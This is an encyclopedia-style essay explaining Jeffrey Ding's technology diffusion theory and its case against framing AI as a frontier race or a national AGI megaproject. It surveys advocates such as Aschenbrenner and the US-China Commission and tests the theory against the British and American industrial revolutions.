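# Technology diffusion theory and the case against an AI race or an AI megaproject

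## What do the arguments for an AI race and an AI megaproject claim?

Technology diffusion theory is a political science explanation of why one great power overtakes another in wealth. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who has set it out most fully, holds that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a major new technology most widely, whoever invented it. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the theory serves as an objection to two related views. The first, the frontier-race framing, is that US-China competition in AI is a contest to build the most capable systems first. The second, the megaproject framing, adds that a state should concentrate money, computing power and talent in one national effort to win that contest, on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

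All sides use the terms "general-purpose technology" and "diffusion". A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in most sectors and prompts further inventions there. Electricity is the standard example. It lit streets and homes, then drove factory machines, and it made possible products such as the refrigerator that few people had in mind when the first power stations opened. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a country's firms, public bodies and households after it is first introduced. Electricity took decades to spread, partly because a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. Bigger gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

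Economists look for such gains in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Suppose that in one year an economy's output grows by 3 per cent, its capital stock by 3 per cent and its hours worked by 1.5 per cent. If capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds, the extra capital accounts for one percentage point of growth and the extra labour for another. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. Economists usually use it to measure technology's contribution, though it also includes measurement errors and the effects of better management. The rearranged electric factory would raise total factor productivity.

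A power transition occurs when a rival overtakes the leading great power, and this dispute is chiefly about economic productivity. The United States overtook Britain around the turn of the twentieth century, as American cities and factories were beginning to adopt electricity. Ding and the advocates of a race disagree about what that episode implies for AI.

### The call for a race

American fears of losing to China in AI date from 2017, when China's State Council published a national AI plan. That December, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. The paper opened with a warning from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, that the United States no longer had unchallenged technological supremacy.

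Schmidt returned to the subject with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on wars between rising and ruling powers. Their essay, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), describes China as a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military applications of AI. They expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years, and China to then catch up and quickly pass it. As evidence, they cited China's 900 million WeChat Pay users, compared with 22 million American users of Apple Pay; its AI patent filings, which were 2.5 times the American total in 2018; and its 185,000 computer science graduates a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States.

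Some of this evidence is about using AI and some is about inventing it, a difference Allison and Schmidt recognized. They wrote that China's mass of data would give it the advantage if the next decade was one of implementation, but that the United States would have the advantage if progress came from breakthroughs like deep learning, because it can recruit researchers from the whole world. They called for a national effort to win, though not for a single state project. The effort would build on immigration of top talent and on American platforms, and would include cooperation with Beijing where neither side could be safe alone.

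### The call for a megaproject

That demand grew out of a more dramatic forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a capable person can, to be followed soon by superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the survival of free countries depends on reaching superintelligence before authoritarian ones do.

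A later chapter, *The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The closest model he offers is the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the project need not involve outright nationalisation. He calls his main claim descriptive, a prediction of what Washington will do once it takes AGI seriously, though most of the chapter argues that no better option exists.

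Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission endorsed the idea. This twelve-member body, which Congress created in 2000, reports each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations and identifies ten as the most important. The first of those ten is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members voted for the report.

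The Commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It recommends giving the government broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends giving items needed for AI development a "DX rating", the top grade in the system the Pentagon uses to move its orders to the front of suppliers' queues. Private firms would therefore do the work under government contract. The recommendation came at a time of broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, according to Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

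### The framing in 2026

Since then, talk of an AI race has become routine in American government. The Trump administration declared at the start of its July 2025 AI Action Plan that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), collect further examples in their critique *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the integration of AI into various military systems, predicted that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". He added that moving too slowly carries greater risks than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if the United States falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

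More recent statements are at least as strong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing down geopolitical rivals.

People who talk about winning the AI race mean different things by it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), a history of the idea, some senior officials under President Biden feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, while he was the administration's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American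 technology. People in Washington sometimes call the drive to export that technology "diffusion" too, but Ding's theory is about how a technology spreads through a country's own economy.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has widened its view. Its working paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on what China gains by using AI in its factories and collecting the resulting data. It warns that even successful controls on the computing power used to train AI may not stop China from building advantages from that use and data.

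### Four premises

The case for an AI race and an AI megaproject rests on four premises. Not every advocate holds all four, and Aschenbrenner's versions are usually the strongest.

The case for an AI race or megaproject starts from the claim that at some point in the development of AI, being first matters greatly. In most industries, a firm that trails by a year sells a slightly worse product for a year. AI might be different because AI could do AI research itself. Once it can, each generation of systems helps to build a better one, and the leader's advantage grows while the follower is still approaching the same point. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think the early stages of this loop are arguably already visible in the use of coding agents for AI engineering. Aschenbrenner argues that if the loop runs fast, AI could go from roughly human ability to substantially superhuman ability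 in a few months, and a country that came second by those few months might never catch up.

The argument also requires that a lead at the threshold turn into national power. Aschenbrenner supports this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. If billions of automated scientists and engineers compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's was.

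He thinks such an advantage could even undermine nuclear deterrence, since better sensors might find hidden submarines and swarms of small drones might disable missiles before launch. He also considers economic growth of tens of per cent a year plausible if robots take over physical labour, which would let the leader far outproduce everyone else within a decade at most. Writers on AI call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a "decisive strategic advantage".

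Other versions of the premise are less exotic. Allison and Schmidt observe that the country at the frontier is the first to learn which weapons have become obsolete. Britain learned how dangerous submarines were in 1914, when a single German submarine sank three British armoured cruisers in one morning. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the Commission's chapter on technology, argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will "tip the balance of power" and gain economic benefits well into the century.

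The case for urgency depends on the premise that a rival, China, is mobilising its state to reach the same goal. Allison and Schmidt call this a "whole-of-nation campaign" and trace it to 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say Xi Jinping reacted by declaring that China had to lead in AI. China then set targets to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some fields by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. (Their source for these targets is Ding's testimony to the Commission.) Xi also named five companies as national champions, among them Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and the state supports its champions with subsidies and government data. Cities compete to install the sensors and cameras that supply AI systems with data.

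The Commission traces China's state-led technology programmes back to Project 596, which produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964. Later examples include the state research programmes of 1986 and 1997 and Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with market-share targets for electric vehicles, robots and phone chips. The Commission says that under Xi, the Party has tightened its control over research and spent heavily on the technologies it considers decisive. The Commission acknowledges that the results have been mixed and the waste considerable, but credits sustained state support with giving China clear advantages in some industries, such as batteries.

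Aschenbrenner writes of what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, and argues that the United States should plan on facing an all-out effort. He does not claim that Beijing was already racing in 2024, so his position is more careful than his reputation suggests. He argues that China could then outbuild the United States, since it added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that it could steal the algorithms. AI laboratories have made the argument more bluntly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

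Advocates of a megaproject also claim that concentrated national effort is the way to win. One reason is scale. Aschenbrenner expects the largest computing cluster to cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts, and he thinks the binding constraint will be industrial mobilisation, above all the supply of electricity. Another reason is secrecy. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are in effect the finished system, so anyone who copies them has it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is right, faster progress at private firms would speed up China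 too, without widening America's lead.

Aschenbrenner also argues for a single project on safety grounds. He doubts that competing firms would slow down at a dangerous moment, because each would fear the others. A single project with a two-year lead could use six months of it to make its systems controllable, which a two-month lead would not allow. He also thinks weapons this powerful belong under an elected government's chain of command, not under a chief executive's control.

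The portrait of a mobilised China supports the last two premises, because it gives the claim about Beijing its content and makes a national project look like the natural response. A rival that can direct capital, data, power stations and spies towards one goal seems too much for a handful of American firms that split the available chips between them and guard their own secrets. Project 596 is a useful precedent for this argument because the same state succeeded at the same kind of task. The inference is older than the current debate. Transformer, drawing on reporting in the *New Yorker*, recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company could match it only with billions of dollars of public money. One of the officials came to regard the story as a sales pitch.

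Ding disputes the link between being first and being powerful. He classes AI, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology whose economic rewards go to the country that uses it in the most firms and sectors, wherever the first systems came from. On that view, racing to the frontier is misdirected effort, whether private laboratories or a national project does it.

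## How does the spread of a technology make one country richer than its rivals?

*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), the doctoral thesis behind Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that a country becomes the leading economy when its productivity grows faster than that of the other great powers for decades. Ding chooses productivity because it largely determines how rich a country becomes in the long run. Other common measures, such as the trade balance in high-technology goods or a country's share of the world's top firms, cover only a small part of the economy.

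He limits the question to great powers, meaning countries whose economies are both large and efficient. Before the First World War, Australia had the highest output per hour worked in the world but too few people to be a great power. China had the largest total output during the first industrial revolution, but it does not count either, because supporting its huge, poor population used up its surplus.

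Economic leadership matters to Ding because military and political leadership have tended to follow it, a pattern he takes from the historian Paul Kennedy. One exception is Japan in the 1980s, which had a very large economy but modest armed forces. Ding's claim about technology is also conditional. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that his book does not try to explain everything about Britain's rise. He tries to explain how, if technology drove that rise, the period's inventions led to economic leadership.

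### Leading-sector theory

The standard answer in international relations is leading-sector theory, the claim that economic leadership goes to the country that dominates innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The economic historian Walt Rostow listed these industries as cotton textiles, then railways and iron, then steel, chemicals and electricity, then cars. The political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson used the idea to explain why leading powers rise and decline.

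Their explanation is based on the product cycle, which the economist Raymond Vernon devised to account for patterns in international trade. A firm invents a product and sells it at home. While nobody else can make it, the firm can charge more than competition would allow. Once the home market is full, the firm exports. Foreign firms then learn to make the product themselves, production becomes routine, and the monopoly profit disappears.

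Gilpin extended this cycle from single products to entire economies. If the key inventions of a period cluster in one country, that country collects a whole industry's monopoly profits while the industry is growing fastest, and those profits help its economy pull ahead of its rivals. Modelski and Thompson, whom Ding quotes, had an extreme case in mind, in which one economy "literally dominates the leading sector during its phase of high growth".

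The gains therefore come early. Abraham Newman and John Zysman compare the process to picking up money scattered on the ground, large notes first and small ones later. Once factories in many countries can make the product, it gives no country an advantage, and whoever invents the next one can take the lead.

People who see AI as a race to the frontier borrow much of the logic of leading-sector theory, since they treat invention as the prize and imitation by rivals as the danger. But the strongest advocates of this view go further than the theory does. Gilpin and his successors expected every lead in innovation to fade as others caught up, whereas Aschenbrenner expects a lead in AI to widen.

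### Diffusion theory

Diffusion theory builds on work by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in 1995 described general-purpose technologies as "engines of growth". Ding takes his definition of these technologies from them and from later writers. To meet it, a technology must be widely used, and industries must use it for many different things. Almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, so the screw does not qualify. Most of the benefit must also come from changes in other technologies and in the way people organise work around the technology.

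Ding regards the most basic part of the definition of a general-purpose technology as its ability to lead to further inventions across many sectors. In practice, such a technology keeps improving because so many kinds of users find new problems for its makers to solve, though in principle it could arrive in finished form.

After a breakthrough in such a technology, firms in several advanced countries soon learn to produce it. Firms in other industries gain little from it until they redesign their work around it, as factories had to do with electricity. The redesign takes new equipment and skills, and these firms' demands prompt the technology's makers to improve it. Productivity rises across the economy only after many industries have done this. The first dynamo for industrial use appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not give American manufacturing its big boost in productivity until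 the 1920s. Trajtenberg and another economist, Elhanan Helpman, called the early period of slow gains "a time to sow" and the later period of faster growth "a time to reap".

Ding argues that the gains from a technology can go to a country other than the inventor's because advanced economies are good at copying. Their firms can imitate or license a new technology quickly, even in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where patents offer unusually strong protection. He cites econometric studies which find that differences in long-run growth among advanced countries owe more to imitation than to innovation. With electricity, the United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, but by 1913 American capacity to generate alternating current was more than double that of Germany, which ranked second.

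Ding acknowledges that inventing a technology and adopting it are not completely separate. Knowledge about a general-purpose technology tends to spill over to other firms in the same region, and historians of electricity have found that countries with firms at the frontier had an easier time electrifying. A lead in invention can therefore help with adoption, but Ding argues that it helps too little to decide the contest among countries that can all make the technology. This does not mean that a country could do without any access to it.

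### Where the theories disagree

Ding compares the theories on four dimensions:

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Late, after decades of adaptation |
| What gives a country its advantage | A monopoly on innovation | Wider adoption than its rivals achieve |
| How many industries gain | A few, mostly new | Many, old and new |
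| Which institutions help | Those that produce top scientists and inventors | Those that widen the pool of ordinary engineers |

Applying the two theories to the same invention can produce different winners. Electricity appears on Rostow's list and on every list of general-purpose technologies. For the late nineteenth century, a leading-sector theorist would point to Germany's large share of the world's electrical equipment exports, while Ding looks at how many American industries ran on electricity.

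In other cases the theories pick out different technologies. Cotton textiles and cars have each been the largest industry in several Western economies, but neither has general uses. Machine tools had very general uses in the nineteenth century, though the industry that made them was neither new nor large.

Ding makes a similar distinction in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, where he says that excitement about China's electric vehicles falls into a "leading sector" trap. He says that advances in AI are changing electric vehicles, for instance by predicting when parts will need maintenance, but advances in electric vehicles are not changing AI. This comparison helps rank two technologies, but it does not establish how general a technology has to be before the theory applies.

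The theories also overlap. Some leading-sector scholars say that their industries have broad spillovers too, so finding that a technology helped many sectors would not by itself show which theory is right. The clearest disagreement is about timing. Thompson's theory predicts that the leading country will pull ahead while the new industry is young, whereas Ding's predicts that it will do so after the technology has become routine, by which time leading-sector theorists expect its effect on the ranking of countries to have faded.

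### Why skills are the bottleneck

Even when rich countries can all obtain a general-purpose technology, one may use it more than the others. Ding attributes this to skill infrastructure, the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to apply the technology. Other institutions, such as industry standards bodies, also help a technology spread, but he thinks they depend on the same skills.

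Buying a machine is easier than putting it to use, because somebody has to install it, repair it and adapt it to a brewery or a shipyard, and then do so again when a better version comes out. Ding notes that France struggled to absorb new machinery during the first industrial revolution because it lacked the mechanical engineering talent that Britain had. He gives the most weight to "tweakers" and "implementers", terms he takes from the economic historians Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr, and less to famous inventors.

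A new engineering discipline speeds up the spread of a technology because colleges can then teach thousands of people what a few experts learned on the job. In chemistry, for example, Germany had the better chemists by 1914 and made 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States was the first to establish chemical engineering as a discipline. According to Ding, the United States gained the most once other industries took up chemical processes.

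Training also helps the makers of a general-purpose technology coordinate with the industries that use it. The makers do not know what every industry needs from the technology, and the industries do not know what it will soon be able to do. Engineers with shared knowledge pass information between the two groups, and common standards let firms invest in equipment that will work with other firms' equipment.

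Ding chooses skills over secure property rights and basic infrastructure, which scholars also use to explain growth, because all advanced countries have both, so they cannot explain much about the differences among those countries. Ding also chooses skills over theories that fear of a foreign rival pushes governments into reform. Such theories may explain why a government acts, but they do not identify the reforms that would spread a particular technology.

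The literature on "varieties of capitalism" has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't clearly predict which kind of rich democracy would spread a general-purpose technology faster. It sorts these countries into liberal economies, where workers have general skills and change employers easily, and coordinated ones, where firms cooperate closely and train workers for their own industry. General skills could help a technology move between firms, but so could close cooperation.

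All this makes skills a plausible bottleneck, though it does not prove they are the main one. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, lists competition, access to finance, and technical standards and regulations alongside skills. Ding himself calls skill infrastructure one of many factors and treats it partly as an indicator of how well the others are working. More training might achieve nothing in a country with plenty of engineers but very little credit.

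### Adopting late and using little

"Diffusion" can mean that a technology has reached a country or that the country uses it heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured arrival and use separately in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, which covers 25 technologies, from the spinning spindle to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries.

Comin and Mestieri compare countries' adoption curves, which have roughly the same shape. For telephones, the curve plots the number of lines relative to the size of the economy, on a logarithmic scale, against time. It climbs steeply at first and then settles into steadier growth. If a country started later, its curve lies further to the right, and the distance is its adoption lag. A curve that is lower even after allowing for the country's income and late start shows that the country uses less of the technology, which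 Comin and Mestieri describe as a lower intensity of use. They can estimate a lag even where records of the first years are missing, because the curve bends most sharply soon after adoption begins.

Countries adopted a technology an average of 42 years after its invention. The lag fell from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet, and poor countries narrowed the gap in adoption time with rich ones. But the average country used these technologies only 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries did, and this difference was larger for recent inventions than for old ones.

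Comin and Mestieri then put their estimates into a model of economic growth to see how much of the world's income inequality they could reproduce. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The adoption patterns account for about three quarters of the increase. The late arrival of technologies explains a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, while the divergence in the twentieth came from differences in how intensively countries used them.

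This is good evidence that whether a country has a technology is a poor guide to how much it gains from it. It is weaker evidence for the rest of diffusion theory. It compares the West with everyone else, whereas Ding's theory is about a few powers near the technological frontier. Comin and Mestieri say that they do not intend to explain why intensity diverged, so their results cannot show that skills were responsible. They also infer lags and intensities from the shape of a curve that their model assumes, although the curve fits the data reasonably well.

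There are early signs that the pattern is changing. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, adding recent digital and renewable-energy ones. The average lag was 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those since 2000. Overall, developing economies still used technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies, but the gap seems to be closing for technologies introduced since 2000. If it closes, differences in use will separate countries less than they did in the twentieth century.

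### An invented example with two countries

Some made-up numbers show how a country can adopt a technology later than its rival and still end up richer. Suppose that countries A and B start with equal productivity, and that a new technology raises productivity by 30 per cent in any part of the economy that adopts it. The share of output produced with the technology in year t is

K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

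This is the S-shaped logistic curve that the economist Zvi Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn in the United States in 1957. K is the ceiling, the share that the country eventually approaches. The midpoint, m, is the year the country reaches half its ceiling, and r sets the speed of adoption. In both countries, r is 0.3. A adopts early but narrowly, with K = 0.3 and m = 10. B reaches its midpoint five years later, at m = 15, but adopts more widely, with K = 0.7.

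In year 10, A is at its midpoint, so 15 per cent of its output uses the technology. Multiplying that share by the 30 per cent gain raises productivity in the whole economy by 4.5 per cent. In B the share is 0.7 / (1 + e^1.5), or 12.8 per cent, and the gain is 3.8 per cent. Later years look very different:

| Year | A: share of output | A: productivity gain | B: share of output | B: productivity gain |
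|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 4.5% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 19.4% | 5.8% | 20.2% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 28.6% | 8.6% | 57.2% | 17.2% |
| 30 | 29.9% | 9.0% | 69.2% | 20.8% |

B passes A around year 12. Until then, A leads by at most about 0.9 percentage points. An observer in year 10 would see A ahead on every available statistic and might reasonably conclude that A had won.

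The result depends on the different ceilings and on the length of B's delay. If A also had a ceiling of 0.7, its early start would keep it ahead throughout, but its lead would peak at about 7.5 points between years 12 and 13 and shrink to 0.2 points by year 30. If B kept its high ceiling but reached its midpoint only in year 25, A would at one stage be more than 6 points ahead, and B would not pass it until about year 24.

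The example also leaves out effects that a believer in the race would want to include. A's early start neither raises its own ceiling nor speeds up its later progress, A cannot keep the technology from B, and the benefit per user is the same in both countries. Changing any of these assumptions could keep A in front. The logistic curve is also a simplification. Fink and colleagues point out that adoption usually stops following it once researchers measure how intensively people use a technology, and here K has to stand for both breadth and intensity of use.

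### Objections to the theory's concepts

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in *Asia Policy*, and Ding replied in the same issue. The reviewers mostly accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors, but they question whether the theory's main concepts are precise enough to use in advance.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University whose earlier work Ding places in the leading-sector tradition, thinks the theory is useful only in retrospect. Electricity is easy to recognize now as a general-purpose technology, but a government deciding what to support today has no such hindsight. If it cannot tell which technologies are general-purpose, Drezner writes, the distinction makes no practical difference. If green technology turns out to have wider uses than AI, for example, a country that built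 institutions to spread AI would probably have the wrong ones.

Ding replies that forecasters can do better than guess. The economist Sergio Petralia has developed a measure that takes the patents using vocabulary related to a technology and counts how many technological classes they fall into. A technology that appears in many classes is a better candidate than one confined to a few. Ding also mentions the European Commission's attempt to identify "key enabling technologies".

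Petralia's measure is a partial answer. It can detect that a technology has broad uses long before productivity statistics do, and it does not depend on knowing which country later became rich. But it needs a reasonable number of patents, so it will not help much with a technology that has only just appeared. It also records where inventors see uses, and some of those uses will never be profitable. The measure is probably good enough to distinguish AI from electric vehicles, but it is less reliable for choosing between two technologies that both look broad.

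Adoption is hard to measure. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks in the same roundtable who decides what counts as successful uptake. He writes that systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy in practice, and that people tend to overstate what they achieve.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, political scientists at the University of California, Irvine, would like Ding to say in advance what makes skill infrastructure effective, including what gets universities to change their curricula or work with industry. Otherwise, there is a risk of circular reasoning, in which the spread of a technology is taken as proof that a country's training system was good, and the good training system is then used to explain the spread.

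Ding concedes that he does not specify the arrangements for teaching engineering. He says their format has changed too much, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third. Their function is still to broaden and systematise the engineering knowledge that a given technology needs.

That reply is partly reasonable, since researchers could count engineers or course places without looking at later productivity, then check whether the countries with more of them went on to adopt more technology. But it does not help a minister choose between funding universities and funding apprenticeships. It also leaves some room for picking the indicator after the fact, because a researcher who knows which country won can usually find some type of training in which it was ahead.

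Drezner also complains that the theory is "devoid of politics". A technology that raises productivity still creates losers, who may resist it, and Ding says little about how governments deal with them. If the causes of a power transition come decades before it, the politicians who could prevent it also have very little incentive to try. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes block a technology deliberately, and cite the Trump administration's efforts against renewable energy. They also ask whether a country that depends on foreign platforms and standards can control how fast it adopts new technology. Ding's reply does not address this question.

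On the delay, Ding answers that governments do sometimes invest for the long term, and he cites the programmes for training scientists and engineers in the CHIPS and Science Act, the American semiconductor law of 2022. Even short-sighted leaders could avoid doing harm, for example by not turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers. He adds that his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect great powers, and he leaves it to policymakers to apply the answer.

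Ding's most interesting suggestion is that support for a leading sector helps a small group of firms, while the benefits of spreading a technology go to a large and scattered group. Scattered groups are usually harder to organise, which would help to explain why governments so often prefer national champions to technical colleges. Ding also wonders whether decentralised systems of science and education respond faster when the demand for skills changes. He rightly presents these as questions for further research. The theory explains reasonably clearly what happens to a country that spreads a technology widely, but it explains much less about why only some governments let that happen.

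## Does the history of the industrial revolutions support the theory?

Ding tests the theory on the three periods most often called industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead of the Netherlands and France in the decades around 1800. The United States overtook Britain before the First World War, while Germany, which looked stronger in science, did not. Japan closed most of the gap with American productivity by the early 1990s and then stalled. For each period, Ding asks whether diffusion theory or leading-sector theory better predicts when the gains came, which country got them and how many industries shared in them.

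This design depends heavily on Japan's failure. Countries that dominate new industries might also tend to spread general-purpose technologies, in which case a study of only successful countries couldn't show which of the two caused their success. Etel Solingen and Xinyue Wei, in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, think Japan solves this problem because it had the dominant industries but not the widespread use of computers.

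| Period | Main candidates for leading sector | Technology Ding emphasises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery | Britain takes the lead |
| 1870–1914 | Chemicals, steel, electrical equipment | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States takes the lead |
| 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics, semiconductors | Computers | The United States keeps the lead |

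Choosing the entries in the third column involves judgement. For the first period, Ding also considered the steam engine and the factory system, and many readers would expect electricity in the second.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that output in cotton, the standout industry of the day, grew by almost 13 per cent a year in the 1780s and by roughly half that rate in the decades that followed. But productivity across the British economy hardly rose before 1800 and accelerated only afterwards. Ding takes this as evidence against leading-sector theory, which predicts that the biggest national gains come while the new industry is growing fastest.

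Iron fits his timetable better. In 1784 Henry Cort patented a way of turning brittle pig iron into workable wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal. Britain made about 68,000 tons of pig iron in 1788 and about 1.4 million in 1840. Over the same decades, mechanics in mills, mines, farms and workshops replaced wooden machine parts with iron ones, which lasted longer and could be cut more accurately. The steam engine affected the economy later still. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that it added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, six decades after James Watt's first patent.

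The argument about cotton has a weakness, though. An industry does not necessarily contribute most to the economy when it is growing fastest, and cotton was still small in the 1780s. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Gregory Clark credits textiles with around two fifths of the rise in British efficiency between the 1760s and the 1860s, and iron and steel with only a few per cent. Ding could reasonably answer that much of the gain in textiles came from iron machines, and that growth accounting records it in the industry that used them. But if so, we cannot use these figures to choose between the theories, although they still give some support to the case for cotton.

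The evidence on skills is stronger. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied the careers of 759 British mechanics and engineers, mostly people who improved and installed machines that others had invented. Many of them published their work and joined public debates about technology, so techniques spread between workshops. More than 40 per cent never took out a patent. Meisenzahl and Mokyr also found that textiles followed a different pattern from other industries, and they warn against generalising from textiles.

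The paper machine illustrates what such people did. Nicolas-Louis Robert, a Frenchman, invented it in the 1790s, but Bryan Donkin, an English engineer, turned the idea into a machine that papermakers could rely on.

Some of the evidence in this sample fits Ding's theory poorly. Most of the engineers learned their trade as apprentices, and formal education played only a small part. The mechanics' institutes that Ding cites became common only in the 1820s, when Britain was already well ahead. Britain did have a wide pool of mechanics, but it owed more to masters taking on apprentices than to any institution that a government could have copied.

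A later study gives the skills explanation independent support. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared English counties and found that industry grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little, even though cheap coal is the best-known alternative explanation of Britain's rise. Ding argues against the coal explanation in ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, saying that the Netherlands already had cheap access to coal by the time iron machinery took off, yet used the machinery less than Britain did.

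### The United States, 1870 to 1914

Germany never passed Britain in total factor productivity, as Ding points out in the ECIPE interview, but the United States did. Yet Germany had a near-monopoly on synthetic dyes, and ambitious American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates. If leadership in science and new industries decided economic power, Germany should have replaced Britain.

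Ding attributes American success mainly to interchangeable manufacture, which contemporaries called the American system. A gunsmith in 1800 filed each part until it fitted one particular gun. With interchangeable parts, any trigger fits any gun of the same model, so the factory needs fewer skilled fitters and a gun's owner can order a replacement part by post. Factories need machine tools to make parts this precisely. These are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal to an exact shape.

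Machine tools are general-purpose because very different products require the same few operations. A milling machine can cut the parts of a gun, a sewing machine or a bicycle, and a toolmaker who solves a problem for one customer can sell the solution to the others. Brown & Sharpe, a Rhode Island firm, designed its universal milling machine in the early 1860s to cut the grooves in drills, and then found buyers in many trades. The bicycle makers of the 1890s passed their methods to the first car factories.

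This took a long time. The US Army began paying its armouries to pursue interchangeable parts in the early nineteenth century, partly so that soldiers could repair their muskets in the field. David Hounshell shows in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) that Singer, the largest maker of sewing machines, still employed workers to file parts into shape in the 1880s. The delay fits Ding's theory. The armouries fit it less well because they were a state effort with a military purpose, although the economic benefit came only after private firms in other industries adopted the methods.

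In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, Ding says that American firms used machine tools in more industries than firms in Britain, France and Germany did, although all three countries built very sophisticated tools and were stronger in science. His best figure for this is that in 1907 American manufacturing used machinery more than twice as intensively as German or British manufacturing. The United States therefore did not owe its position to a monopoly on inventing machine tools.

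He also has evidence that the gains were broad. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, measured how much of American productivity growth came from the industries behind the "great inventions", such as electricity, chemicals and the internal combustion engine. Between 1899 and 1909 those industries supplied 29 per cent and the rest of the economy supplied 71 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few new industries drove most of the growth.

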